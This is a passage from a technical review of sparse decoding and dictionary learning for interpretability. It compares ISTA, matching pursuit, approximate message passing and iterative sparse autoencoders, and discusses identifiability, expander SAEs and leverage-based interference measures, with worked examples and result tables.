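A larger constant λ gives smaller values but a less exact fit. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), a simple solver, takes the same correction step as IHT, then moves every entry towards zero by ηλ, setting to zero any entry smaller than that in magnitude. FISTA, the "fast" version, adds momentum from the previous step. ISTA's distance from the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of iterations, and FISTA's shrinks in proportion to 1/t². Both commonly need dozens of iterations or more, each requiring at least as much computation as a matched filter.

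The LASSO penalty distorts the estimated values. With λ = 0.1, the solution in the example is (0.87, 0.87, 0, 0.05). The estimates for the two features that are present are too low, and the absent fourth feature has a small positive value. Setting small values to zero and then refitting the rest by least squares would correct both errors here.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

An ordinary evaluation would not catch OMP's mistake in the example, because OMP's answer is as sparse as the correct one and reproduces the activation vector perfectly. But an interpreter who trusted that answer would report two absent features and miss both active ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise argue that if a sparse autoencoder's feature values are wrong, the interpretation is wrong, however good the reconstruction. Low reconstruction error is therefore necessary for a correct decoding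 but not sufficient.

The ambiguity comes from the dictionary. Unique decoding of two active features requires every set of four directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible with three neurons. Basis pursuit succeeded because the true activations happened to have the smaller sum of absolute values. If the network had activated feature 4 at 1.73 and feature 3 at −1, basis pursuit would still have returned features 1 and 2, also with zero error.

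Extra knowledge about the features can remove such ambiguities. If values cannot be negative, OMP should pick the largest positive inner product instead of the largest absolute one, a rule that Mendoza-Smith uses in practice. In the example, this version picks e₄, then e₁, then e₂, and the last refit sets the value of e₄ to zero, so it needs three steps to find the correct two features.

### Decoders from hyperdimensional computing and communications

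Engineers who design their own codes can measure how much a better decoder helps, because they know the true message. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues compared ten decoders for vector-symbolic architectures in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (2023). They stored sequences of random symbols in 500-entry vectors, using alphabets of 5, 15 and 100 symbols. Each combination of a symbol and a position acts as one feature, and exactly one feature is active at each position.

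The standard decoder in this field is the matched filter. A corrected linear readout, similar to the pseudoinverse, clearly improved on it for the alphabet of 5, but the advantage faded for larger alphabets, as one would expect if more random directions cover the space more evenly. Other decoders used "explaining away", which means guessing every symbol, then decoding each position again after subtracting the guesses for all the other positions from the vector. This works well until too many first guesses are wrong, when the subtraction adds noise and accuracy drops sharply. Subtracting one symbol at a time, starting with the most certain, made the decline more gradual.

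The best results came from hybrids that combined the LASSO with this confidence-ordered subtraction:

| Alphabet size | Previous record, bits per dimension | Best hybrid, bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

The hybrids needed several orders of magnitude more operations than the matched filter. They also lost their advantage when the vector was no longer a clean sum. With small alphabets and strong added noise, the matched filter was the first decoder to rise above chance, and matching pursuit built on it did as well as the hybrids or better. When Kleyko and colleagues clipped every entry of the vector to −1, 0 or 1, the simple linear readouts did best. These results matter for trained layers because the linear model of activations is only approximate there, and elaborate decoders may fit structure that doesn't exist.

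Sparse superposition codes, which Andrew Barron and Antony Joseph introduced for noisy channels, are even closer to the linear model. The sender and receiver share a random dictionary divided into k sections. To encode a message, the sender chooses one direction from each section and transmits the weighted sum of those directions. Barron and Joseph's decoder recovers the choices successively, and its error probability falls almost exponentially with code length at any rate below the channel's capacity (the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible). At practical lengths, however, the decoder works only at rates well below capacity.

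*Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding* (Rush, Greig and Venkataramanan, 2015) replaced it with approximate message passing. Each iteration resembles an iteration of IHT, with two changes. First, the residual includes a correction term, based on the previous residual, that cancels the dependence that builds up as the decoder reuses the same dictionary. The scores then behave like the true values plus Gaussian noise, and the decoder can calculate the size of that noise in advance. Second, the decoder converts the scores in each section into probabilities and uses those as its next estimate, so it doesn't have to commit to a choice early. The amount of computation is proportional to the size of the dictionary.

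In one simulation, the code had 512 sections of 1,024 directions each, a signal 15 times as powerful as the noise, and a rate of 70% of capacity. This corresponds to 512 active features out of 524,288 in about 3,660 dimensions. Most of the 100 runs had no errors, and over 95% had fewer than five wrong sections. For comparison, Vompa's formula guarantees a linear readout of 512 equally strong features only with about 76,000 dimensions.

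Part of this performance comes from design choices that a trained network may not share. The decoder relies on exactly one feature being active per section, and the proofs assume Gaussian directions. The proof that the code reaches capacity also uses strengths that the designers chose to decay exponentially from section to section. Greedy search works because of these unequal strengths, since it can decode the strong sections first and remove their interference before decoding the weak ones.

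### Sparse autoencoders as one-pass decoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix, adds constants, and applies a nonlinearity that sets most of the results to zero. This is almost the first iteration of the algorithms above. When ISTA is restricted to nonnegative values and starts from zero, its first iteration computes ReLU(ηWᵀh − ηλ), which has the form of a ReLU encoder with a negative bias. A TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest scores, corresponds to the first iteration of IHT. In both cases the SAE can learn a matrix other than Wᵀ, so it can include something like the pseudoinverse correction, but the encoder cannot use the residual to revise its estimate as later iterations of ISTA and IHT do.

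Such an encoder is amortised, meaning that it learns to find good feature values during training and then processes each new input in a single pass. The drawback is the amortisation gap, the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse solution. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse solution for every activation.

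O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity, isn't flexible enough to recover the features exactly, even when the dictionary allows perfect sparse decoding. The result holds when two or more features can be active and there are more features than neurons. To see why for a ReLU encoder, suppose feature i is on and the encoder outputs its correct value. Turning on any other feature j must not change that value, so the readout vector for i has to be perpendicular to every other feature's direction wⱼ. But with more features than neurons, some wᵢ is a weighted sum of the other directions. Its readout vector would then have to be perpendicular to wᵢ as well and could not respond to feature i at all.

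In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) give a related result that allows for noise. If two feature directions overlap without being parallel, no single inner product followed by a scalar function gives the exact probability that either feature is active. Evidence for one feature should lower the probability of the other by an amount that depends on the rest of the activation vector. The result covers most common SAEs but not TopK encoders, which keep or drop a feature depending on all the other scores.

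The cleanest way to measure the gap is to keep a trained dictionary fixed and change only the decoder. Mendoza-Smith tried several sparse decoders on trained SAEs in which each direction involves only a few neurons. OMP improved reconstruction the most but is slower than the one-pass encoder.

### What iterative encoders gain

Another option is to build the iterations into the SAE and train the dictionary together with them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) did this with plain matching pursuit and called the result MP-SAE. On four vision models, with 25 times as many dictionary directions as neurons, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than standard SAEs at the same number of active features. The number of steps can also be changed after training. Each step removes a component perpendicular to the new residual, so extra steps cannot increase the reconstruction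 error. A TopK SAE's reconstruction often gets worse when it uses more features than it was trained to use.

Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE's dictionary with those of standard SAEs by measuring cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one direction and any group of r others. MP-SAE's coherence was higher across the whole dictionary but lower among the features it selected for the same input. A sequential encoder can handle similar directions because, once it has subtracted one of them, little of the remaining input lies along the others. It can therefore reconstruct inputs well without low coherence across the whole dictionary. The method is still greedy, and its designers warn that it may suit some feature structures poorly and break down under extreme noise.

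Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from a TopK encoder's output and refines it through several IHT iterations with learned step sizes. The comparison in the table below used layer 5 of CLIP, a vision model, on pictures of pets, and layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B on short children's stories. Each SAE had four times as many features as neurons and could use at most 32 at once. The loss columns give the increase in prediction error after replacing the original activations with the reconstruction, averaged over three training runs.

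| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

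On CLIP, any form of iteration helped, and the choice of algorithm mattered little. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, while IHT gained almost nothing from four iterations and did worse than a single pass when run for more. The methods in the last two rows of the table used equal computation, so the amount of computation doesn't explain the difference.

Vompa attributes the difference to how quickly the feature values decay. CLIP's active features have fairly similar strengths, whereas a few of Qwen3-4B's are far larger than the rest. Matching pursuit can remove the largest features first and then look for smaller ones in what remains, but IHT adjusts all the features at once, so errors in the largest values disturb the others. This agrees with the theory of greedy search and with the design of sparse superposition codes, although the evidence comes from only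 two models. A practical first step is to plot the sorted feature values from an ordinary SAE and prefer matching pursuit if they fall steeply.

The Qwen3-4B results also show the problem with judging a decoder by its reconstruction. All five encoders explain between 99.88% and 99.90% of the variance, but the loss they add differs by a factor of three. A few giant values probably account for most of the variance, so an encoder can score almost perfectly while getting many small features wrong.

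If full iteration is too slow, the decoder can make a one-pass guess and then refine it briefly. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) found that this often gave a good balance of quality and speed on image benchmarks.

Better reconstruction from an iterative encoder doesn't always bring better features. Vafaii and colleagues describe the results on language models as mixed because MP-SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs, but their features did worse in probing tests. Their own iterative method, BeFOND, did improve the features. With 524,000 features on the same model, a classifier using a single feature averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data. But BeFOND also learns its dictionary by a different rule, so it's unclear from this comparison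 how much of the gain comes from the decoder.

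## Finding the feature directions when the code is unknown

The decoders in the previous section all require a complete dictionary W, but someone studying a trained network has only its activation vectors. If N of these vectors form the columns of a matrix H, the linear model becomes H = WF, where each column of F lists the feature values on one input. Both W and F are unknown.

Without further assumptions, the data cannot settle what W is. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

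WF = (WM)(M⁻¹F)

so WM is another dictionary that reproduces every activation vector. Sparsity narrows the choice, because for most M the new feature values M⁻¹F are no longer sparse. Reordering the features, rescaling them or flipping their signs never changes the sparsity, but this ambiguity is harmless, since an interpreter has to name the features anyway. The difficulty is that other wrong dictionaries may survive too.

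### Identifying codes and identifying dictionaries

Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish two levels of identifiability. Code identifiability means that, for a known dictionary, each activation vector has only one sparse explanation. It depends only on the dictionary, and the restricted isometry property at order 2k guarantees it. Dictionary identifiability means that the activation vectors together determine the dictionary, and it also depends on the data.

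Suppose features 1 and 2 are active together on many inputs, with varying strengths. The activation vectors then fill part of the plane through w₁ and w₂. Many other pairs of directions span the same plane, so we can't tell from these inputs which pair the network uses. If features 1 and 3 are active together on other inputs, those vectors fill part of a second plane, and the two planes meet only along w₁. Enough overlapping combinations can determine every direction this way.

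The argument fails if features 1 and 2 always occur together, because no plane then contains one direction without the other. It also fails if their strengths keep a constant ratio, because the vectors then lie on a single line and look like one feature. Finally, it fails if too many features are active at once, because the subspaces for different combinations are then so large that they overlap beyond the directions of their shared features.

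*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) turns these requirements into formal assumptions. One is that, for every feature, two random inputs must have some chance of sharing that feature and no other. Natural language probably violates this, because any two texts that mention a dog also both mention an animal. If the two features have similar strengths, a dictionary can replace the "dog" direction with the sum of both directions and use one fewer feature on every text about dogs, so sparsity favours the wrong dictionary.

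### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong directions

Two small dictionaries for a layer of two neurons show why low reconstruction error is not enough. Dictionary A has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has the columns (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. Both can reproduce any activation vector exactly:

| Activation vector | Feature values under A | Feature values under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |
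| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1.49, −0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | −0.75, 1.49 |

Suppose the network uses A. If both features are always active, A and B give the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features, and the sum of absolute values can even be lower for B, as it is in the first row. Inputs with a single active feature distinguish A from B, but only for a method that rewards using fewer features. If an SAE may use two features of either sign on every input and is trained only to minimise reconstruction error, it can do equally well with either dictionary.

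Nelson and colleagues build their impossibility theorem on the same construction, with all four columns in one dictionary. They show that for any encoder that uses this dictionary, another encoder achieves the same error while activating different features. So two training runs could learn the same directions and still differ in which features are active.

Correct directions do not guarantee correct feature values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with two neurons and the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly these directions returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the vector perfectly but misses the third feature and wrongly ranks the first above the second. A sparse decoder would give the same answer, because three active features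 are too many to recover from two neurons.

Cui and colleagues prove, for a simplified SAE without biases, that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error when the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The feature values are guaranteed to be right only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no input has more than one active feature.

### Training on some combinations and testing on others

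A decoder that has learned the real features should also work when familiar features appear in a new combination. The three colour arrows from the first section show how a linear probe can fail this test. Suppose a probe is trained to detect whether red exceeds 0.5, on data that mixes red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue. The only boundary that is perfect in training runs parallel to the green arrow, because adding green must not change the answer. On mixtures of red and blue, this probe detects red only when it exceeds 0.5 by more than the amount of blue. If both amounts are uniformly random, the probe finds a quarter of the inputs where red exceeds 0.5. A decoder that uses the three directions can avoid this mistake, because there is only one way to produce a mixture of red and blue from at most two colours with no negative amounts.

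Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at once. The directions were random, and there were enough neurons for sparse decoding (for example, 47 neurons for 100 features). When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. Every feature appeared in training, but some combinations did not.

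They compared four ways of obtaining a dictionary and decoding with it. The iterative decoder was FISTA, the fast LASSO solver from the previous section. The last column gives the average correlation between the recovered and true feature values after the best one-to-one matching, so 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

| Method | Dictionary | Decoder | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
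| SAE | Learned jointly with the encoder | One pass | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE dictionary with FISTA | Taken from the trained SAE | FISTA | About the same |
| Classical dictionary learning | Updated in alternation with the feature values | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| Oracle | The true directions | FISTA | At least 0.95 |

The oracle's correlation stayed at 0.83 or higher on the new combinations, and a classifier trained on its feature values detected with about 97% accuracy whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Sparse decoding therefore solves the problem if the dictionary is right. Using a better decoder with the SAE's dictionary barely helped, which suggests that the main fault is in the learned directions. Their lengths were correct, and varying the FISTA penalty over three orders of magnitude did not close the gap.

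The SAEs also did poorly with more training data. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning improved from a correlation of about 0.5 with 100 training vectors to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 with up to 100,000 vectors, and JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned threshold for each feature, got worse with more data. On new combinations, a classifier using the classical method's feature values reached 88% accuracy, a linear probe on the raw activations reached 68%, and all the SAEs did worse than the probe.

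At 5,000 features, every method without access to the true directions failed, including classical dictionary learning. The cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. ReLU SAEs activated about 120 features per input when 10 were truly active, and under 1% of the activated features were correct. TopK SAEs activated the right number of features, but only 3% were correct.

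It is unclear how much of this failure comes from the size of the dictionary. The experiments that varied the number of features had only 5,000 training vectors, so with 10 of 5,000 features active at a time, each feature appeared in only about 10 vectors. The test with more data covered only 100 features. Nelson and colleagues trained their SAEs with 4,096 features on 512 million activation vectors from a language model. The synthetic results are convincing evidence that SAEs can learn wrong directions from ample data, but weaker evidence that classical dictionary learning would fail on large dictionaries with enough data.

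Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried classical dictionary learning on two language models. They trained classifiers on the resulting feature values for eight text datasets, with these average accuracies:

| Model | Dictionary size | Classical dictionary learning | SAE | Probe on raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

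On Gemma-2-2B, the classical method beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six. These results show that the method is practical for a model of this size. They don't test the main claim, because the datasets did not withhold any combination of features, and the classical method changes both the dictionary and the decoder.

### Wrong directions or a weak encoder?

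In 2024, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt attributed the problem to the encoder, proving that no one-pass encoder can recover all sparse feature values exactly. The later paper, which Klindt co-wrote, puts more emphasis on the dictionary. The two results are compatible because an SAE needs both good feature directions and a good way to recover the feature values, and the worse of the two limits the outcome.

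In TopK SAEs with 100 features, the encoder was the limiting factor. The learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the features the encoder activated were correct. The encoder's values had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true values, while FISTA reached 0.87 with the same dictionary. At 5,000 features, the learned directions were wrong, and FISTA could not compensate.

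A more powerful encoder may still fail on new combinations of features. In a version with three features and two neurons, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. The larger encoder recovered the feature values almost perfectly on combinations from the training data, but it represented the new combination using the old ones.

Mendoza-Smith found that orthogonal matching pursuit, an iterative decoder, reduced the reconstruction error of his language-model SAEs by 15 to 25% compared with their own encoders. This is good evidence that the encoders are weak, but it isn't evidence that the feature directions are right, because a better decoder can also reduce the error when the directions are wrong.

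### Making SAEs agree with each other

Nobody can compare a language model's learned dictionary with the true one, but it is easy to train an SAE twice and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues therefore define identifiability as agreement between runs, up to the order and sign of the features. They make three changes to the TopK SAE:

- Feature values can be negative. A standard SAE often needs two opposite directions for one feature that can take either sign.
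- A penalty pushes groups of directions that are likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. This is a restricted isometry condition only for the combinations that occur in the data, which makes it possible to estimate.
- The encoder runs for five steps instead of one.

They prove that two SAEs with low reconstruction error will have nearly the same directions and feature values if both satisfy this restricted isometry condition and the data is varied enough. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof in the proof assistant Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varied feature strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

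On synthetic data with random directions, the full method had nearly the same active features in two runs. The overlap (shared features divided by all features active in either run) was 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the standard TopK SAE. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard SAE because the true feature values could be negative. It would have needed up to 8,192 directions to represent 4,096 signed features, but had only 4,096.

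The results on activations from the language model Pythia-160M were much less clear:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active sets | Similarity of directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With signed values | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With signed values and the penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With both and the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

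Allowing signed values increased stability the most, and adding the penalty reduced it somewhat. The version with the lowest reconstruction error was the least stable. On the vision model DINOv2, the five-step encoder again reconstructed best and agreed least between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Anyone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would have picked the least reproducible one on both models.

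Even perfect agreement would not show that the features are the ones the network uses, and Nelson and colleagues do not claim that it would. Their guarantee covers only the data distribution used in training, so it does not extend to new combinations of features.

### When the network preserves enough information

A dictionary can be hard to find even when the activations contain everything needed to recover the features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks that learn to classify inputs whose labels depend on sparse features through a compressing matrix. Their condition for recovery is based on the matrix's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is above 2k, any two different sets of feature values with at most k active features each produce different compressed vectors.

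Zhou and Klindt prove that a wide enough network, trained to the optimum, inherits this property from the true matrix. In their simulations, supervised sparse decoding recovered the feature values almost perfectly at every sparsity level they tried. Unsupervised dictionary learning on the same activations reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one feature was active and did worse when more were. The features were therefore recoverable with the right dictionary, but unsupervised learning did not find it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that supervised SAEs could restore the match between two networks with the same features, while unsupervised SAEs restored it only partly.

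The width condition also matters, because Zhou and Klindt show that the best encoding is generally nonlinear when the network has fewer neurons than the labels effectively require. In that case, a linear dictionary does not describe the activations correctly, and better dictionary learning would not help.

### Expander graphs

Another way to make sparse codes unique is to restrict which dictionaries the SAE can learn. Mendoza-Smith's Expander SAEs borrow an idea from combinatorial compressed sensing, in which a sparse bipartite graph determines which dictionary entries are nonzero. Here the graph connects features to neurons, with no connections within either group. Each feature connects to c randomly chosen neurons, and its direction can have nonzero entries only at those neurons. Training adjusts the entries but not the connections.

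The graph is an expander if every small set of features connects to many different neurons. Formally, any set of s features, with s at most 2k, must connect to at least (1 − ε)cs neurons, where a small ε means few connections lead to the same neuron. If ε is below 1/2, the set's cs connections reach more than cs/2 neurons. At least one of these neurons must then connect to exactly one feature in the set, because if each connected to two or more, the set would have more than cs connections.

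As in the restricted isometry argument, codes are unique if no combination of up to 2k active features produces the zero vector. In an expander, some neuron connects to exactly one of the features in any such combination, so nothing can cancel that feature's contribution there and the result is not zero. This argument requires every permitted entry to be nonzero. Mendoza-Smith's theorem uses a stronger condition, 2β²ε < 1, which also limits how close to zero the result can come. The flatness factor β is √c times the largest absolute entry in any direction of length 1. It equals 1 when all the permitted entries have the same size and is larger when a few are much bigger than the rest.

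The trained SAEs do not meet this condition. In the main experiment, a layer of 512 neurons had 4,096 features with 64 active at once, so the expansion has to hold for sets of 128 features. With c = 50 connections per feature, such a set has 6,400 connections and would need to reach more than 3,200 different neurons, but the layer has only 512. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for these models.

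The experiments do show a trade-off between storage and accuracy. The table gives the share of the language model's prediction performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as the original, and 0 means it predicts no better than when the layer is set to zero.

| Model and layer | c | Reduction in learned dictionary entries | Expander SAE | Ordinary SAE |
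| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 7 | 73× | 0.817 | 0.947 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 200 | 2.6× | 0.902 | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 7 | 293× | 0.828 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 7 | 293× | 0.608 | 0.958 |

Two language models also rated the coherence of the Pythia features from 1 to 5, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The features scored 2.83 at c = 7 and 3.72 at c = 200, compared with 3.59 for the ordinary SAE.

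One control experiment gives another reason to distrust reconstruction as a measure of the dictionary. On Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary SAE with 240 features scored 0.906 on reconstruction, slightly higher than an Expander SAE with 16,384 features and the same number of learned entries. If the layer is in superposition, it has more features than its 2,048 neurons, so 240 directions can't be a complete dictionary.

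The uniqueness theorem also applies only to codes for a given dictionary. Nothing suggests that a network's features match the connections that the SAE's designer chose at random. If they don't, an Expander SAE could give every activation vector a unique code built from the wrong features.

### Signs of a bad dictionary

Disagreement between training runs is the easiest sign to check. An interpreter can train two SAEs from different random starting points, match their directions by cosine similarity, and then compare which of the matched features are active on each input. Both comparisons are necessary because SAEs with similar directions can still have different active features. The standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had fairly similar directions (0.813), but their active sets had an overlap of only 0.398. Mendoza-Smith compared two ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70M by the inputs that activated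 each feature. For 68% of the features in one SAE, no feature in the other had an overlap of even 0.1, although these SAEs were trained on only 200,000 vectors, which is very few. If two runs disagree about a feature, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but runs that agree may still share a mistake, such as merging "dog" with "animal".

A dictionary may also split one feature over several directions. Opposite directions that are never active together could be the positive and negative halves of a single feature. A group of directions whose values keep a constant ratio over many inputs may also be a single feature. In the earlier example with two neurons, dictionary B represents dictionary A's first feature with its own two features, always in the ratio 2 to −1.

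The third sign, a collapse on new combinations, takes more work to detect. An interpreter can choose two properties with reliable labels, remove every text that has both, train the dictionary and a classifier on the rest, and test them on the removed texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does this for natural language. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the dictionary or its encoder has learned which features usually occur together instead of the features themselves. A small drop is weaker evidence, because a dictionary can be equally bad on both kinds of input. With 10,000 synthetic features, classical dictionary learning did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, but its estimates had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true feature values.

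## Comparing learned feature directions with a random code

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections assume that feature directions are random and that features become active independently of one another. We have no reason to expect training to produce either property. An interpreter who has a feature dictionary can test the directions in seconds from the dictionary alone, but testing independence also requires feature values from real inputs.

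### The floor on average interference

When features outnumber neurons, every linear readout picks up some interference, and the average amount has a minimum. Let M be the m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·wⱼ, the response of feature i's readout to feature j. Calibrate each readout so that the diagonal entries equal 1. The average square of the other entries is then at least

(m − d)/(d(m − 1))

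Like the earlier lower bound for linear readouts, the proof uses the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), which equals m, and its rank, which is at most d. Suppose each feature's own direction serves as its readout, so that M is symmetric. Then the trace is the sum of at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and the sum of all the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Since the eigenvalues total m, the sum of their squares is smallest when d of them equal m/d, which gives d(m/d)² = m²/d. Subtracting m for the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives the floor. A similar argument with singular values covers all other readouts.

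The square root of the floor is the Welch bound from the section on capacity. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap, while the floor is a lower limit on the average squared overlap, which is easier to bring down to its limit. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the floor is about 0.00024.

### Leverage

The leverage of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

The leverage hᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Writing wᵢ exactly as a combination of the other directions requires coefficients whose squares add up to at least hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), so a low leverage means that small coefficients are enough. The leverages of all m features add up to d.

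With the calibrated pseudoinverse, which minimises squared interference, the total on feature i from all the other features is 1/hᵢ − 1. Averaging over all features and dividing by the floor gives the ratio

R = d/(m(m − d)) × (1/h₁ + … + 1/hₘ − m)

The leverages have a fixed sum, so the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when every leverage equals d/m. R is then exactly 1, and any unevenness makes it larger. With this readout, the distance from the floor therefore measures how unevenly leverage is spread, and the features with the lowest leverage affect it most.

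The three colour arrows at 120° are an example of the even case. Here WWᵀ is 3/2 times the identity matrix, so each leverage is 2/3 and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The squared interference on each feature is 1/(2/3) − 1 = 1/2, with 1/4 coming from each of the other two features. The floor is (3 − 2)/(2 × 2) = 1/4, so R = 1. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, the arrows form an equiangular tight frame, the only kind of arrangement that also meets the Welch bound.

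Leverage is less even across the four features in three neurons from the section on decoders. Each of the three axes has leverage 5/6, and the diagonal direction has 1/2. The squared interference is 0.2 for each axis and 1 for the diagonal, for a total of 1.6. The minimum for four features in three dimensions is 1.33, so R = 1.2.

Calibration is essential because making every readout vector ten times shorter reduces both the interference and the signal tenfold. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed the calibration constraint in 36 optimisation runs, and gradient descent shrank the readouts almost to zero.

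### Why being near the floor proves little

A random code spreads its leverage almost evenly without any training. Borobia and colleagues drew seven random Gaussian codes with the same shapes as published dictionaries, and the random codes' ratios were between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

A useless code can even reach the floor exactly. Suppose two neurons store four features, with features 1 and 3 along the first axis and features 2 and 4 along the second. Every leverage is 1/2, so R = 1, yet no decoder can distinguish feature 1 from feature 3.

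A ratio near 1 therefore means little unless it is compared with the ratio for a random code of the same shape. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the mean squared overlaps of the most important features closely match the theoretical minimum. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, which is almost as close to the minimum when features far outnumber neurons, so the match is not evidence that the features are arranged unusually efficiently.

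The comparison must also use the same readout for both codes. With the matched filter, random codes in 128 dimensions averaged 2.0 times the floor with 256 features and 1.07 times with 2,048. The matched filter's ratio is worth computing as well as R, because the pseudoinverse can hide heavy overlap between directions. If all the directions share a large common component, the pseudoinverse removes it and R can stay near 1.

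### Released dictionaries are further from the floor

Borobia and colleagues computed R for 40 released matrices, after scaling every column to length 1. Of these, 24 are SAE dictionaries and 16 come from the ordinary layers of a language model, LFM2.5-350M. This breakdown is from the abstract and agrees with the detailed results, but the introduction describes all 40 as SAE dictionaries. The columns of the 16 language model matrices are the directions in which single neurons write to the residual stream, so they are not estimates of features. The lowest and highest values of R both come from SAEs.

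| Matrices | Number | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random codes | 7 | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| SAEs on a randomly initialised SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| SAEs on the trained SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| SAEs on Pythia-160M | 3 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| SAEs on three Qwen models | 11 | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| All released matrices (random codes and randomly initialised model excluded) | 40 | 1.0055–1.2018 |

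Every released matrix had a higher ratio than the random code of its shape. The two sets of SmolLM2 dictionaries help explain why. EleutherAI, a research group, trained both sets with the same method, on the same data and at the same ten layers, but one set used the trained model and the other used a copy with random initial weights. The trained model's dictionary had the higher ratio at all ten layers, so most of the uneven leverage seems to come from what the model learned rather than from SAE training itself. The randomly initialised set is still slightly above its random control, at 1.0001. The study includes only one such pair of models.

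Even at R = 1.2018, the best linear readout has on average only 20% more squared interference than the floor, or about 10% more in typical size. But badly placed features can have much more interference than the average. If m is much larger than d, a feature with a tenth of the average leverage has about ten times the average squared interference. An interpreter should therefore look at the whole distribution of leverages, especially the lowest ones.

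R depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. On Qwen3-8B, R was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer tested, but not all the other models followed this pattern. On one Pythia layer, increasing the dictionary from 4,084 to 65,536 features barely changed R. Over the same range, the standard deviation of the leverages relative to their mean rose from 0.28 to 0.47, so it is a poor substitute for R.

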